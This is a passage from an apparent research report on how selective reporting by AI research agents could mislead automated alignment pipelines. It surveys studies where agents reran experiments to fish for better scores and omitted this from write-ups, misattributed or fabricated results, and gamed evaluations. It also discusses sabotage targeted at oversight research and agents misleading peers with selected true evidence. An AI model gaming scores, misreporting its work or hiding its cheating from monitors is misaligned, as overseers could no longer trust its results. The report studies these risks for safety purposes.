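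The analogy is weakest for conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Checking whether a method raises a test score is a crisp task, but judging whether the test predicts how a more capable model will behave after release is a fuzzy one that no number of training runs will settle. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that was "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

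Fuzzy questions have no successes and failures to count, so the calculations above don't apply. Selection can still mislead people about which arguments to believe or which tests to trust. The closest parallel in the earlier models is industrial selection, in which drug companies funded researchers who measured irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. A pipeline that gives more compute to whichever approach raises a convenient score could spread that approach in much the same way, even if every agent reports everything it finds.

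### What a false consensus could do to later models

Nobody has observed an automated pipeline reach a false consensus about an alignment method and then train a worse model because of it. The rest of this argument is inference from the models and from how developers might use these pipelines.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. Agent N does the research that supports releasing Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. Parts of this plan already exist in experiments. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

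Suppose a pipeline like this tests a method meant to make models report unfavourable results more honestly. The method works, but two of the nine agents have faulty prompts and report only its failures. The team concludes that the method doesn't help, and the developer leaves it out of the next model's training.

Every copy of the next model then omits results a little more often than it would have if the method had been used. The original fault was in two agents' prompts, and anyone who found it could have corrected it by restarting them, but now the fault is in the weights. If the omissions exceed the break-even share, the new agents will mislead one another about small effects even if none of them is a deviant. They would also run the tests if someone proposed trying the abandoned method again.

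This loop occurs only if the method affects how models do research. If the team had wrongly rejected a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the next model would be easier to misuse, but its experiments would be as reliable as before, so a later team could discover the mistake.

Selective posting could also affect future models through their training data. Wen and colleagues suggest training future research agents on the current agents' logs. Complete logs would include the runs that a biased agent never posted. But if a developer trained on forum posts instead, the next model might learn from a one-sided record and start with a low opinion of the method. All its copies would share that opinion, so it's possible that none of them would test the method.

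Wrongly accepting a useless method has a more direct effect, because the developer believes it has fixed a problem and may release the model more widely or drop other safeguards. If the problem is a familiar one such as sycophancy, users would probably notice it and the developer could respond. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about a model that behaves well until it has the chance to cause serious harm. Scientists usually correct a mistake by acting on the result and seeing what happens, but with such a model they could discover the mistake too late.

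## How selectively AI research agents report today

Two biased agents in a team of nine would be enough to turn the team against a slightly better method if they posted only its failures. It is hard to say how often real research agents report like this, because most studies check more broadly whether an agent's paper matches the work it did. A mismatch can be *fabrication*, where the agent reports a result that no experiment produced, or *misattribution*, where it attributes a real number to the wrong experiment. It can also be *selection*, where every reported number is real and correctly labelled, but the agent has left out others that would change the conclusion.

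Of these faults, only selective reporting is the tobacco strategy. It is also the hardest to find, because a selectively reported number appears in the agent's files where it should.

### Choosing what to report by the test score

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to compare versions, and keep the third (the test set) for a single final measurement. If a researcher tries many versions on the test set and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

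Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for selective reporting in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that write complete machine-learning papers. Each system runs several experiments and uses a built-in judge to choose which one to take further. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects for each system and picked five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on all measures. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A judge that did not use the test scores would have chosen the same experiment before and after the reversal.

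The table shows how often each system chose each experiment, out of 200 choices per column.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
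| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the bottom experiment to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory changed in the same direction, but less.

The reversal is artificial, since experiments that do well in validation usually do well on the test set too. It shows that the judges favour high test scores, but not how much this inflates the results in a typical paper, which depends on the size of the test. If five models are equally good and each gets about half the answers right, the highest score will be about 0.6 percentage points too high on a test of 10,000 examples, the size Luo and colleagues used, and about 4 points too high on a 200-question test, like those in the August alignment study by Chen and colleagues.

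The judge favoured lucky results because the developers gave it access to the test scores. This could happen without any agent deciding to hide anything. The systems also ran on models that newer ones surpassed long ago, so the experiment is better evidence of a design flaw than of how current models behave.

This kind of selection is hard to detect from the finished paper alone. When Luo and colleagues gave a separate language model only the papers, it caught 32% of those with the flaw, its worst result on any of the four flaws they studied, and wrongly flagged 25% of those without it. When they also gave it the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

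### Rerunning an experiment until it looks good

The clearest recent case of selective reporting comes from InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique, run by the research group Epoch AI. Owen's (2026) full report and Owen and Bye's (2026) summary, both titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, conclude that it cannot yet do so.

The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time to find a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen this method.

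Both agents struggled and began to repeat nearly identical training runs. Repeating a run is good practice if the researcher reports all the results, but these agents did it to get a higher score. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset.

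Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye accounted for the technique slowing down training and counted only the legitimate part of the method.

This is biased production, and picking the best run separately for each dataset makes it more effective. If ten runs are equally good, the best score on any one dataset will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. An agent that had to submit the same run for every dataset would gain less, because a run that got lucky on one dataset was probably ordinary on the rest. With four datasets and independent luck on each, its average score would be inflated by only half as much.

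This can badly mislead a reader. Suppose a method succeeds in 55% of runs if it works and 45% if it doesn't, and an agent reports a success whenever at least one of ten runs succeeds. A reader who takes the report for a single run adds 0.20 to the log-odds that the method works. The report should add only about 0.002, because at least one success in ten runs is almost certain either way.

Two agents working on one task can't establish how common selective reporting is. But the case shows that capable recent models sometimes do it without being asked to, and Sol's write-up contained no hint of it.

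### Real numbers in the wrong place

Larger studies have mostly found other faults. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark built with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and listed the conditions a good follow-up paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

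Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the agents' files and found that most of this was not fabrication, though commentators have tended to call it that.

The official verdicts came from a language model that judged each paper four times against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Papers failed 52% of the time on criteria that compared the paper with the code, and 38% of the time on criteria that required numbers to be traceable to recorded results. A typical failing paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Failures were rare on the criteria for more blatant cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code (1%). The failure rate for selective reporting was 5%.

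Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers by hand. Of these, 45 were not results, and 158 were traced to the right source. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning they were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The last 6 had no source that anyone could find. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Even the six with no source may not be invented, because an agent can work out a figure while writing and never save it.

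Some of the errors are careless. One paper reported a quantum circuit overhead of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was the time, in seconds, that a step had taken. Other papers reported a competing method's score as the new method's, or presented the result of a single run as the average of several.

Selective reporting is the failure closest to the tobacco strategy, and its 5% rate is reassuringly low, but that may be an undercount. In InnovationEval, the fishing was visible in the transcripts, whereas this judge worked mainly from the files an agent left behind, where a deleted or overwritten run would leave no trace. Misattribution can also hide selection. An agent that reports one repetition as an average does more harm if it picked the best one, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted errors by where each number came from, not by whether it made the agent's method look better.

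The overall pass rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. It passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6.

Agents differ even more than judges do. OpenAI's Astra passed the official integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among three somewhat older agents, each of which wrote 39 computer science papers. Two of the researchers inspected every paper along with its code and results.

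| Share of papers with each fault | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts the code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small or too narrow | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work departs from the plan or the paper | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues call the faults in the first row fabrication. Some clearly were, since Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. But the category also covers wrong settings and numbers that don't match the files, many of which Alfaqeeh and colleagues might have called misattribution. We therefore can't tell from the two studies whether agents have become less likely to invent results.

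The third row matters for the tobacco models even if every report is honest. Codex rarely misreported anything, and it often described its own papers as pilot studies. But a propagandist needs small honest studies, so a pipeline full of agents like Codex would give a biased summariser plenty of material while producing few false reports.

### Agents that gave up their best claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against widespread cherry-picking. The researchers took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 model budget. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, the people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

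Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what they expected. Seven of the eleven who answered thought the agent would cherry-pick results or try analyses until one worked. Four thought it would misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded.

Neither prediction came true. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more appealing. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. One agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its paper's main claim.

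The lead agents could hand work to subagents, which were less reliable. The logs contained five cases where a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The lead agents had instructions to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five, so none of the errors reached the papers. The lead agents were much warier of the results they received than the readers in the tobacco models are.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that left its reruns out of the write-up in InnovationEval. Here it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. The difference may lie in what each task rewarded. Agents in InnovationEval had to produce a technique that beat a strong baseline, so a negative result was a failure, whereas agents in the shadow evaluation had to write a publishable paper, which can report a negative result. Zhang and colleagues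 noticed that AI reviewers gave papers credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not, and the agents in the shadow evaluations got much of their feedback from AI reviewers.

Habitually settling for negative results is also risky. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model's input data no longer resembled its training data. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

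The agent behaved much like the scientists in the bandit model who give up on the better treatment after an unlucky study, though it concealed nothing. If a whole team did the same, it could reach a false consensus without a propagandist. Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to gaming the task. The reviewer of the other paper, David Africa, thought its results came from "post hoc choices", a milder complaint than cherry-picking but a somewhat similar one.

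The evidence is also thin. It comes from five runs in all, two of them pilots.

### Carelessness, gaming and sabotage

A mislabelled number could be an accident, but the reruns in InnovationEval are harder to excuse, because the transcripts show that both models recognised that rerunning would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think the behaviour is probably *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure. They leave open how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Tobacco companies cared a great deal about what people believed, but an agent can want a high score without caring what anyone believes about its method.

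The same model has also been caught cheating in other tests. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, quotes documentation in which OpenAI acknowledges instances of GPT-5.6 "fabricating research results". METR, an independent evaluator, detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. METR was estimating Sol's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR did not trust either figure.

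Estimates like these depend on catching the cheating, and the model's written reasoning is one of the best places to look for it. Developers could lose this evidence by training against it. If they penalised an agent for writing that it was trying checkpoints until one scored well, it might learn to keep doing so without writing about it. The next evaluator would then find less evidence of cheating in the transcript, though the scores would be just as inflated.

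Sabotage is a more serious charge than gaming a score, because a saboteur intends the research to fail or mislead. Evaluators estimate how prone a model is to sabotage by giving it opportunities to sabotage and counting how often it does so.

If a model commits no sabotage in 300 independent trials, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the nine-agent example, sabotage of 1% of reports at random would hardly matter, since the team has to lose more than 18% of its successful runs before the evidence favors the opposite conclusion. If sabotage is that rare, ordinary score-chasing is probably the bigger threat to a pipeline's conclusions.

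However, an average could be misleading. A model might behave well in nearly all its work and sabotage only research into how people oversee it. Its overall rate of sabotage would then be tiny, even if the rate was high on the questions that mattered most to safety. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

A missing success lowers a reader's confidence by the same amount whether the agent hid it, lost it or forgot it. Whether the omissions lead readers to a wrong conclusion depends on how many there are and whether they favor the same conclusion.

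The team of nine in the earlier example is testing a method that beats the current one in 55% of runs. Together they do 90 runs per round and leave 15 out of their reports.

| What the team leaves out | Successes reported | Failures reported | Average change in log-odds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5 | 40.5 | +1.81 |
| 15 runs at random | 41.3 | 33.8 | +1.51 |
| 15 successes | 34.5 | 40.5 | −1.20 |
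| 15 failures | 49.5 | 25.5 | +4.82 |

Random omissions slow the team down a little, but they would not reverse the average drift even if the agents lost most of their runs, because they remove successes and failures in proportion. Random mislabelling is worse, but it would reverse the drift only if the agents mixed up the new method and the current one in more than half of their comparisons. If they mixed them up in a fifth, the drift would fall to about +1.08.

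Luo and colleagues saw both kinds of choice. They asked each system to pick four datasets from a list of 20, reshuffled each time. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. This is a poor way to choose datasets, but it favours no conclusion. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 18% of the time when it saw only the datasets' names, and 47% of the time when it also saw the best previous score on each dataset.

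In another of their tests, each system could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers had added errors to the test data that lowered one of them. By my count from their results, systems reported only one measure in 25 runs, leaving out the lower one in 13 and the higher one in 12.

Across the 80 runs of that test, then, the omissions had no consistent direction.

Careless errors can favor one conclusion if an agent checks its work selectively. In one shadow evaluation, a replication seemed to contradict the agent's negative finding, so the agent checked the statistics and found a real mistake. It was right to check, but an agent that checks only unwelcome results will correct the errors that count against its conclusion and keep the ones that support it. A careless bug in the team's shared code can also push everyone's results in the same direction.

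An agent that prefers positive results favours whatever new method it is testing, whereas the propagandist in the standard model defends the familiar treatment. If the new method works, the team reaches the right answer sooner but with too much confidence. If the method is worse than the current one and wins only 45% of comparisons, the team will come to favour it once the agents omit more than about 18% of its failures from their reports.

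Readers are most easily misled about methods that make no difference, because honest reports of such methods balance out on average and so don't counteract a reporting bias. If the nine agents each leave out one failure in ten, their reports raise a reader's log-odds by about 0.9 per round. A reader who started at even odds will be 99% confident that a useless method works after about five rounds.

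Mixing models from different companies may not help with this. Fable 5 and Sol have different developers, but both fished for higher scores when the task called for an improvement. When the task called for a paper, Sol reported a negative finding. The direction of an agent's bias may depend more on what the pipeline rewards than on which model is used, though with so few cases this is only a guess.

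## How populations of language models respond to selected true evidence

A one-sided report does harm only if somebody believes it. The original model assumes that its agents take every report at face value, update by Bayes' rule and give each run its proper weight. Researchers have begun to measure how far language models depart from these assumptions, but they usually study one departure at a time and mostly outside research pipelines.

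### How far one result moves a model

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, came closest to the model's setting. They showed language models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one kind of cancer cell. They then revealed up to 16 results from published data on related drugs, genes and cells, and after each result they asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

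On average, the models updated their beliefs in the right direction, but too far. Igoe and colleagues compared each shift in a model's log-odds with the shift that the outcomes justified. The ratio of justified to actual shift would be 1 for a perfect judge. It was 0.13 for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without written reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. Only a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on this task came close to 1, at 0.89.

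If a reader who runs no experiments overreacts to all evidence by the same factor, the scientists' influence and the propagandist's both grow by that factor, so the reader reaches the same conclusion sooner.

Overreaction is more dangerous for researchers who stop testing a method once they doubt it. A ten-run study with four successes lowers a Bayesian agent's credence from 0.7 to 0.61, so the agent keeps testing, but an agent that overreacts threefold drops to 0.41 and stops. Overreaction also weakens the limit that Ville's inequality places on the chance that a scientist in an honest community ever gives up on the better method. For the most hopeful of ten scientists, threefold overreaction raises that limit from 10% to 46%, because contrary evidence of only 2.2 to one is then enough to discourage her.

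Real overreaction is less regular than this. Showing a supporting result and a matching refuting result together should have the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, but for Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined effect differed from that sum by a factor of nearly six in the odds.

The models also gave probabilities that were too low overall, given that half of the hypotheses were true by design. The forecasts of Opus 5 and Sol were not significantly better than answering 50% every time. Starting with low probabilities may be sensible in fields where most new ideas fail, but it helps a propagandist who defends the familiar method. Sceptical readers have the same effect in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations.

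### Repeated evidence and unread evidence

Readers in the tobacco model were easier to mislead when they counted repeated studies twice. Some language models make this mistake and others don't.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources supplied three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source depended on each other, from independent to exact copies. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if they are independent, one if they are exact copies, and something in between if they are partly dependent. The prompt included everything the models needed to work out the exact answer.

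Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol handled independent reports almost perfectly. In all 744 cases, both models followed an instruction to count each source only once, but Shao and colleagues inferred little from that alone. The instruction made the models' answers worse, by almost exactly the amount expected of a model that had been right before it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent. It did better with the instruction when the reports were exact copies, so it had probably been counting copies more than once.

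An agent reading a forum rarely has this much information, and it may not realise that three posts describe the same training run. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recognised that reports shared an origin but did not always use that fact.

Weighing evidence correctly also does little to help an agent that reads only part of it. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two open models search for evidence on 200 medical questions, each with about 16 candidate studies. The agents had only four rounds of searching. The researchers listed the same studies with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. Changing the order shifted the average result of the studies an agent read by about 0.24 on a scale from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support).

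A propagandist among these agents has an option that the original model does not include. If it decides how a pipeline ranks its records, it could mislead the other agents without withholding any records, by ranking the favorable ones first. The others would stop reading before they reached the rest.

### True statements that suggest an unsupported conclusion

A propagandist can also rely on readers to infer an unestablished link between facts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models infer such links. They took 1,090 rumours from Twitter coverage of six public events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash.

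For each rumour, Hu and colleagues had agents use truthful material to prepare a feed of posts that suggested the rumour without presenting it as an established fact. Another agent read the feed without being told which rumour was at issue, and wrote down its conclusions and how confident it was. It then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. The researchers repeated this five times for each rumour with each of 14 models.

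Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The average acceptance rate was 74% for proprietary models and 70% for open-weight ones. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, an agent reported confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs. One feed placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he was the first victim, although the feed did not establish the order of the deaths.

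Review made little difference. When five agents voted, the majority accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When a language-model judge read the original posts and the five agents' reports, it accepted between 58% and 70%.

More reasoning did not help either. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the group's first paper on the subject, found that models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible. In the later study, two small models accepted more rumours when asked to reason step by step. Reasoning may give a model more opportunity to construct the missing link.

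These percentages measure how often the models accepted unsupported claims, some of which may be true. They also reflect both which facts were selected and how the posts presented them. In the Charlie Hebdo material, acceptance was 77% with the full procedure but 27% when a single agent prepared the feed from one prompt, so much of the effect came from presentation. The propagandist in the tobacco model can only choose which results to pass on, not how to present them.

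Rumours on social media also differ greatly from experimental results. A reader can calculate how much weight to give a ten-run study with four successes, so trusting it too much is an arithmetical mistake. Nobody can calculate how strongly an officer's early appearance in a feed suggests that he died first. The closest parallel in alignment research is a similarly fuzzy question, such as whether a set of reassuring test results means that a model is safe to release. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether an agent would miscount training runs.

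*WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot with only two stories, found a similar weakness in models, which tended to pick out conspicuous grounds for suspicion and overlook less obvious evidence that cleared someone. Runs of several different models often ended with the same wrong set of characters.

The case closest to this report's question comes from *Good Science with Suppression*, a blog post by the pseudonymous bigsnarfdude (2026). It describes how one agent's true but selective remarks steered a team of research agents away from valid solutions to a mathematical problem. The post points to code and experiment records on GitHub but appears to have no accompanying paper, so the claim is still unconfirmed.

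### Does it matter who talks to whom?

Two studies of language-model populations that came out in October 2026 have apparently contradictory titles. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how models change their credence in a statement after receiving another agent's credence. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how agents settle on a shared word.

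Dhayalkar tested eight open models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, on true statements, popular myths and unsettled questions. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates landed outside the range between the two agents' opinions, and 5% to 24% moved away from the other agent's view. Standard theories of opinion assume instead that people who talk to each other move towards a weighted average of their views.

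Each model also drifted in its own way. Some became more confident in whatever statement they discussed, true or false, and these small shifts added up over repeated conversations. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, populations of four of the eight models came to believe the myths. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. In real groups of twelve agents, changing the network moved the final credence in false statements by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

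The wording of messages mattered much more than the network. With everything else unchanged, assertive wording produced the lowest average credence in the simulated population for six of the eight models. A propagandist who sounds more certain might therefore persuade these models less.

Passaro and colleagues used a *naming game*, in which pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words and score points if their choices match. Neither word is correct. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using response patterns taken from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Agreement took up to twelve times as long in sparse networks. However, in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won whatever the network.

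The two studies therefore largely agree that the network seldom decides which side wins when nobody is trying to influence the outcome. They differ mainly on *committed agents*, which never change their position. Dhayalkar made up to 10% of the population permanently confident in the true answer. These agents moved the average by at most 0.15 and mostly stopped the others from agreeing. For one model, the share of simulations that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

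Passaro and colleagues found that committed agents could overturn an established word, and that the share of them needed depended heavily on their positions in the network. In the most uneven network, the median share needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected ones.

This conflict is partly only apparent, because a 10% minority is below the 16% median for random positions. Dhayalkar also varied the number of committed agents, not whether they sat at hubs. Yet for the words that GPT-4o populations favored less, a median of 5% to 10% of randomly placed agents was enough, depending on the network, and for Llama the median was well under 1%, so some real conflict remains. The tasks may explain it. Agents in the naming game gain by matching one another, whereas Dhayalkar's agents had no incentive to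 agree and already had opinions about many of the statements.

The agents in both studies had no experiments to run, so neither study could have detected the Zollman effect. The effect may still occur in populations of language models that do research.

Dhayalkar's drift adds a new complication to the bandit model. When an agent's credence is near 0.5, raising it by 0.05 adds 0.20 to its log-odds, as much as an average honest ten-run study does. On false statements, five of the eight models drifted by more than that per exchange, some upwards and some downwards. If research agents drift this much, discussing the results could affect their beliefs more than the results themselves do. But the models were small and much less capable than those that now do research, so the size of the effect may be different in research agents.

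Passaro and colleagues' result about position could matter more for pipelines, because a summariser that everyone relies on is a hub, whereas a forum that everyone reads has no privileged members. The 3% figure won't transfer directly, because research agents don't earn points for agreeing with a hub.

### When agents listen to only a few others

An agent may be able to see everyone's reports and still take in only a few. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, proposed a framework in July that separates what an agent could read from what influences it. The influence of source j on reader i is

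$$C_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

Here s_ij is the source's prominence to that reader, which combines how much the reader sees of it with its standing in the network. The number β (beta) is the width of attention. Suppose an agent reads nine colleagues, one of whom is twice as prominent as each of the others. That colleague gets 14% of the influence if β is 3, 20% if β is 1, 56% if β is 0.3 and 99% if β is 0.1.

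Liu and colleagues measure how much information a group pools by its *effective sample size*, the number of independent opinions that would give an equally accurate average. They prove that if attention is narrow enough and one source dominates, this number is at most eight, however many agents there are. With wide attention, the effective sample size can approach the number of agents, but only if influence runs both ways and every agent hears from the same number of others.

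The researchers then tested copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, that differed only in their persona, private information and position. They controlled attention by choosing which colleagues' messages each agent saw. In one task, 24 agents each held a different clue, and the agent at the hub was confidently wrong. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. When the researchers removed the wrong source, the problem disappeared. Because the researchers set each agent's attention, the experiment shows that narrow attention can do damage, but it doesn't measure how narrow a model's attention normally is.

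In the tobacco model, a reader who can follow only ten scientists becomes easier to mislead as the field grows. In Liu and colleagues' framework, the few sources an agent follows are likely to be prominent ones. A propagandist therefore gains from becoming prominent, because agents read more of its posts and fewer of everyone else's.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Asking several agents for their opinions helps only if they make different mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for how many independent opinions N agents are worth if their answers have a correlation of ρ (rho):

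$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Nine agents count as nine independent sources if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1. The study measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. For single answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.591. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models acting as judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. The table applies the formula to teams of nine.

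| Source of the opinions | Correlation | Nine opinions are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, highest measured | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One model, numerical estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One model, lowest measured | 0.53 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Different models, numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Different models, judging | 0.21 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Treating different judges' votes on the same pair of answers as independent can turn an inconclusive result into a significant one. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs. Counting all 1,000 votes separately gave a test score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, while counting each pair once gave 1.52.

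Shared errors probably explain why voting had so little effect in the Liverpool study. If five agents each had an independent 72% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority would accept it 86% of the time. Majority acceptance instead stayed close to the individual rates, as one would expect if copies of a model usually agree about a given rumour.

Mixing models has limited benefit because different models often give the same wrong answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often than they would if their errors were independent. The difference was 10 percentage points for models with related training and 12 points for models with unrelated training. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.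 A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98% of them.

Copies of a model have correlated opinions, but if nine copies each train a system ten times with separate random seeds, the chance variation in the 90 runs is still independent. Nine favourable runs can be strong evidence even if nine favourable reviews of them are little more informative than one. A human lead should therefore count the runs and give little weight to the number of agents that endorse the conclusion. This works only if the runs don't share a bug or a flawed test, and if the lead can see all of them.

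Copies may also choose the same experiments. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated researchers who must make many linked decisions, such as which data to use and which animals to test a drug on. The researchers could explore alone, copy a successful colleague or ask an AI system. When the system recommended the same practices to everyone, it helped only if the problem split easily into separate parts and the researchers relied on the system moderately. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar approaches and did worse in the long run.

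This simulation doesn't measure what AI has done to science, but it identifies a danger that the bandit model leaves out because that model has only two options. A team of identical agents might never propose the best method, and a propagandist would then have no need to suppress it.

### Which departures help the propagandist

The table shows how much these departures could matter for the earlier team of nine, in which one biased agent posts only its failures, each as a separate result. It compares readers who treat the same posts in different ways.

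| How the reader treats the posts | Average effect in one round |
|---|---|
| Weighs every reported run correctly | Log-odds rise by 0.70 |
| Overreacts twofold to every post | Log-odds rise by 1.40 |
| Ignores the biased agent | Log-odds rise by 1.61 |
| Counts the biased agent's posts twice | Log-odds fall by 0.20 |
| Reads the biased agent and only four honest ones | Log-odds fall by 0.10 |
| Counts each post as one vote | 6.6 votes against the better method, 4.0 for it |

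Repetition and narrow attention help the propagandist most reliably, because either can let the propagandist win when they would otherwise lose. Both would be easy to exploit in a pipeline where agents read a summary instead of the original posts. Overreaction helps the propagandist when it makes honest agents stop testing. Shared errors make a second or third copy of the same model unlikely to detect the selection, though they don't strengthen the selected evidence.

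The departure in the last row would do the most damage, because one biased agent would outweigh eight honest ones. None of these studies tested whether language models give a one-run report less weight than a ten-run report. This is worth testing because Qwen3 made mistakes when combining just two results.

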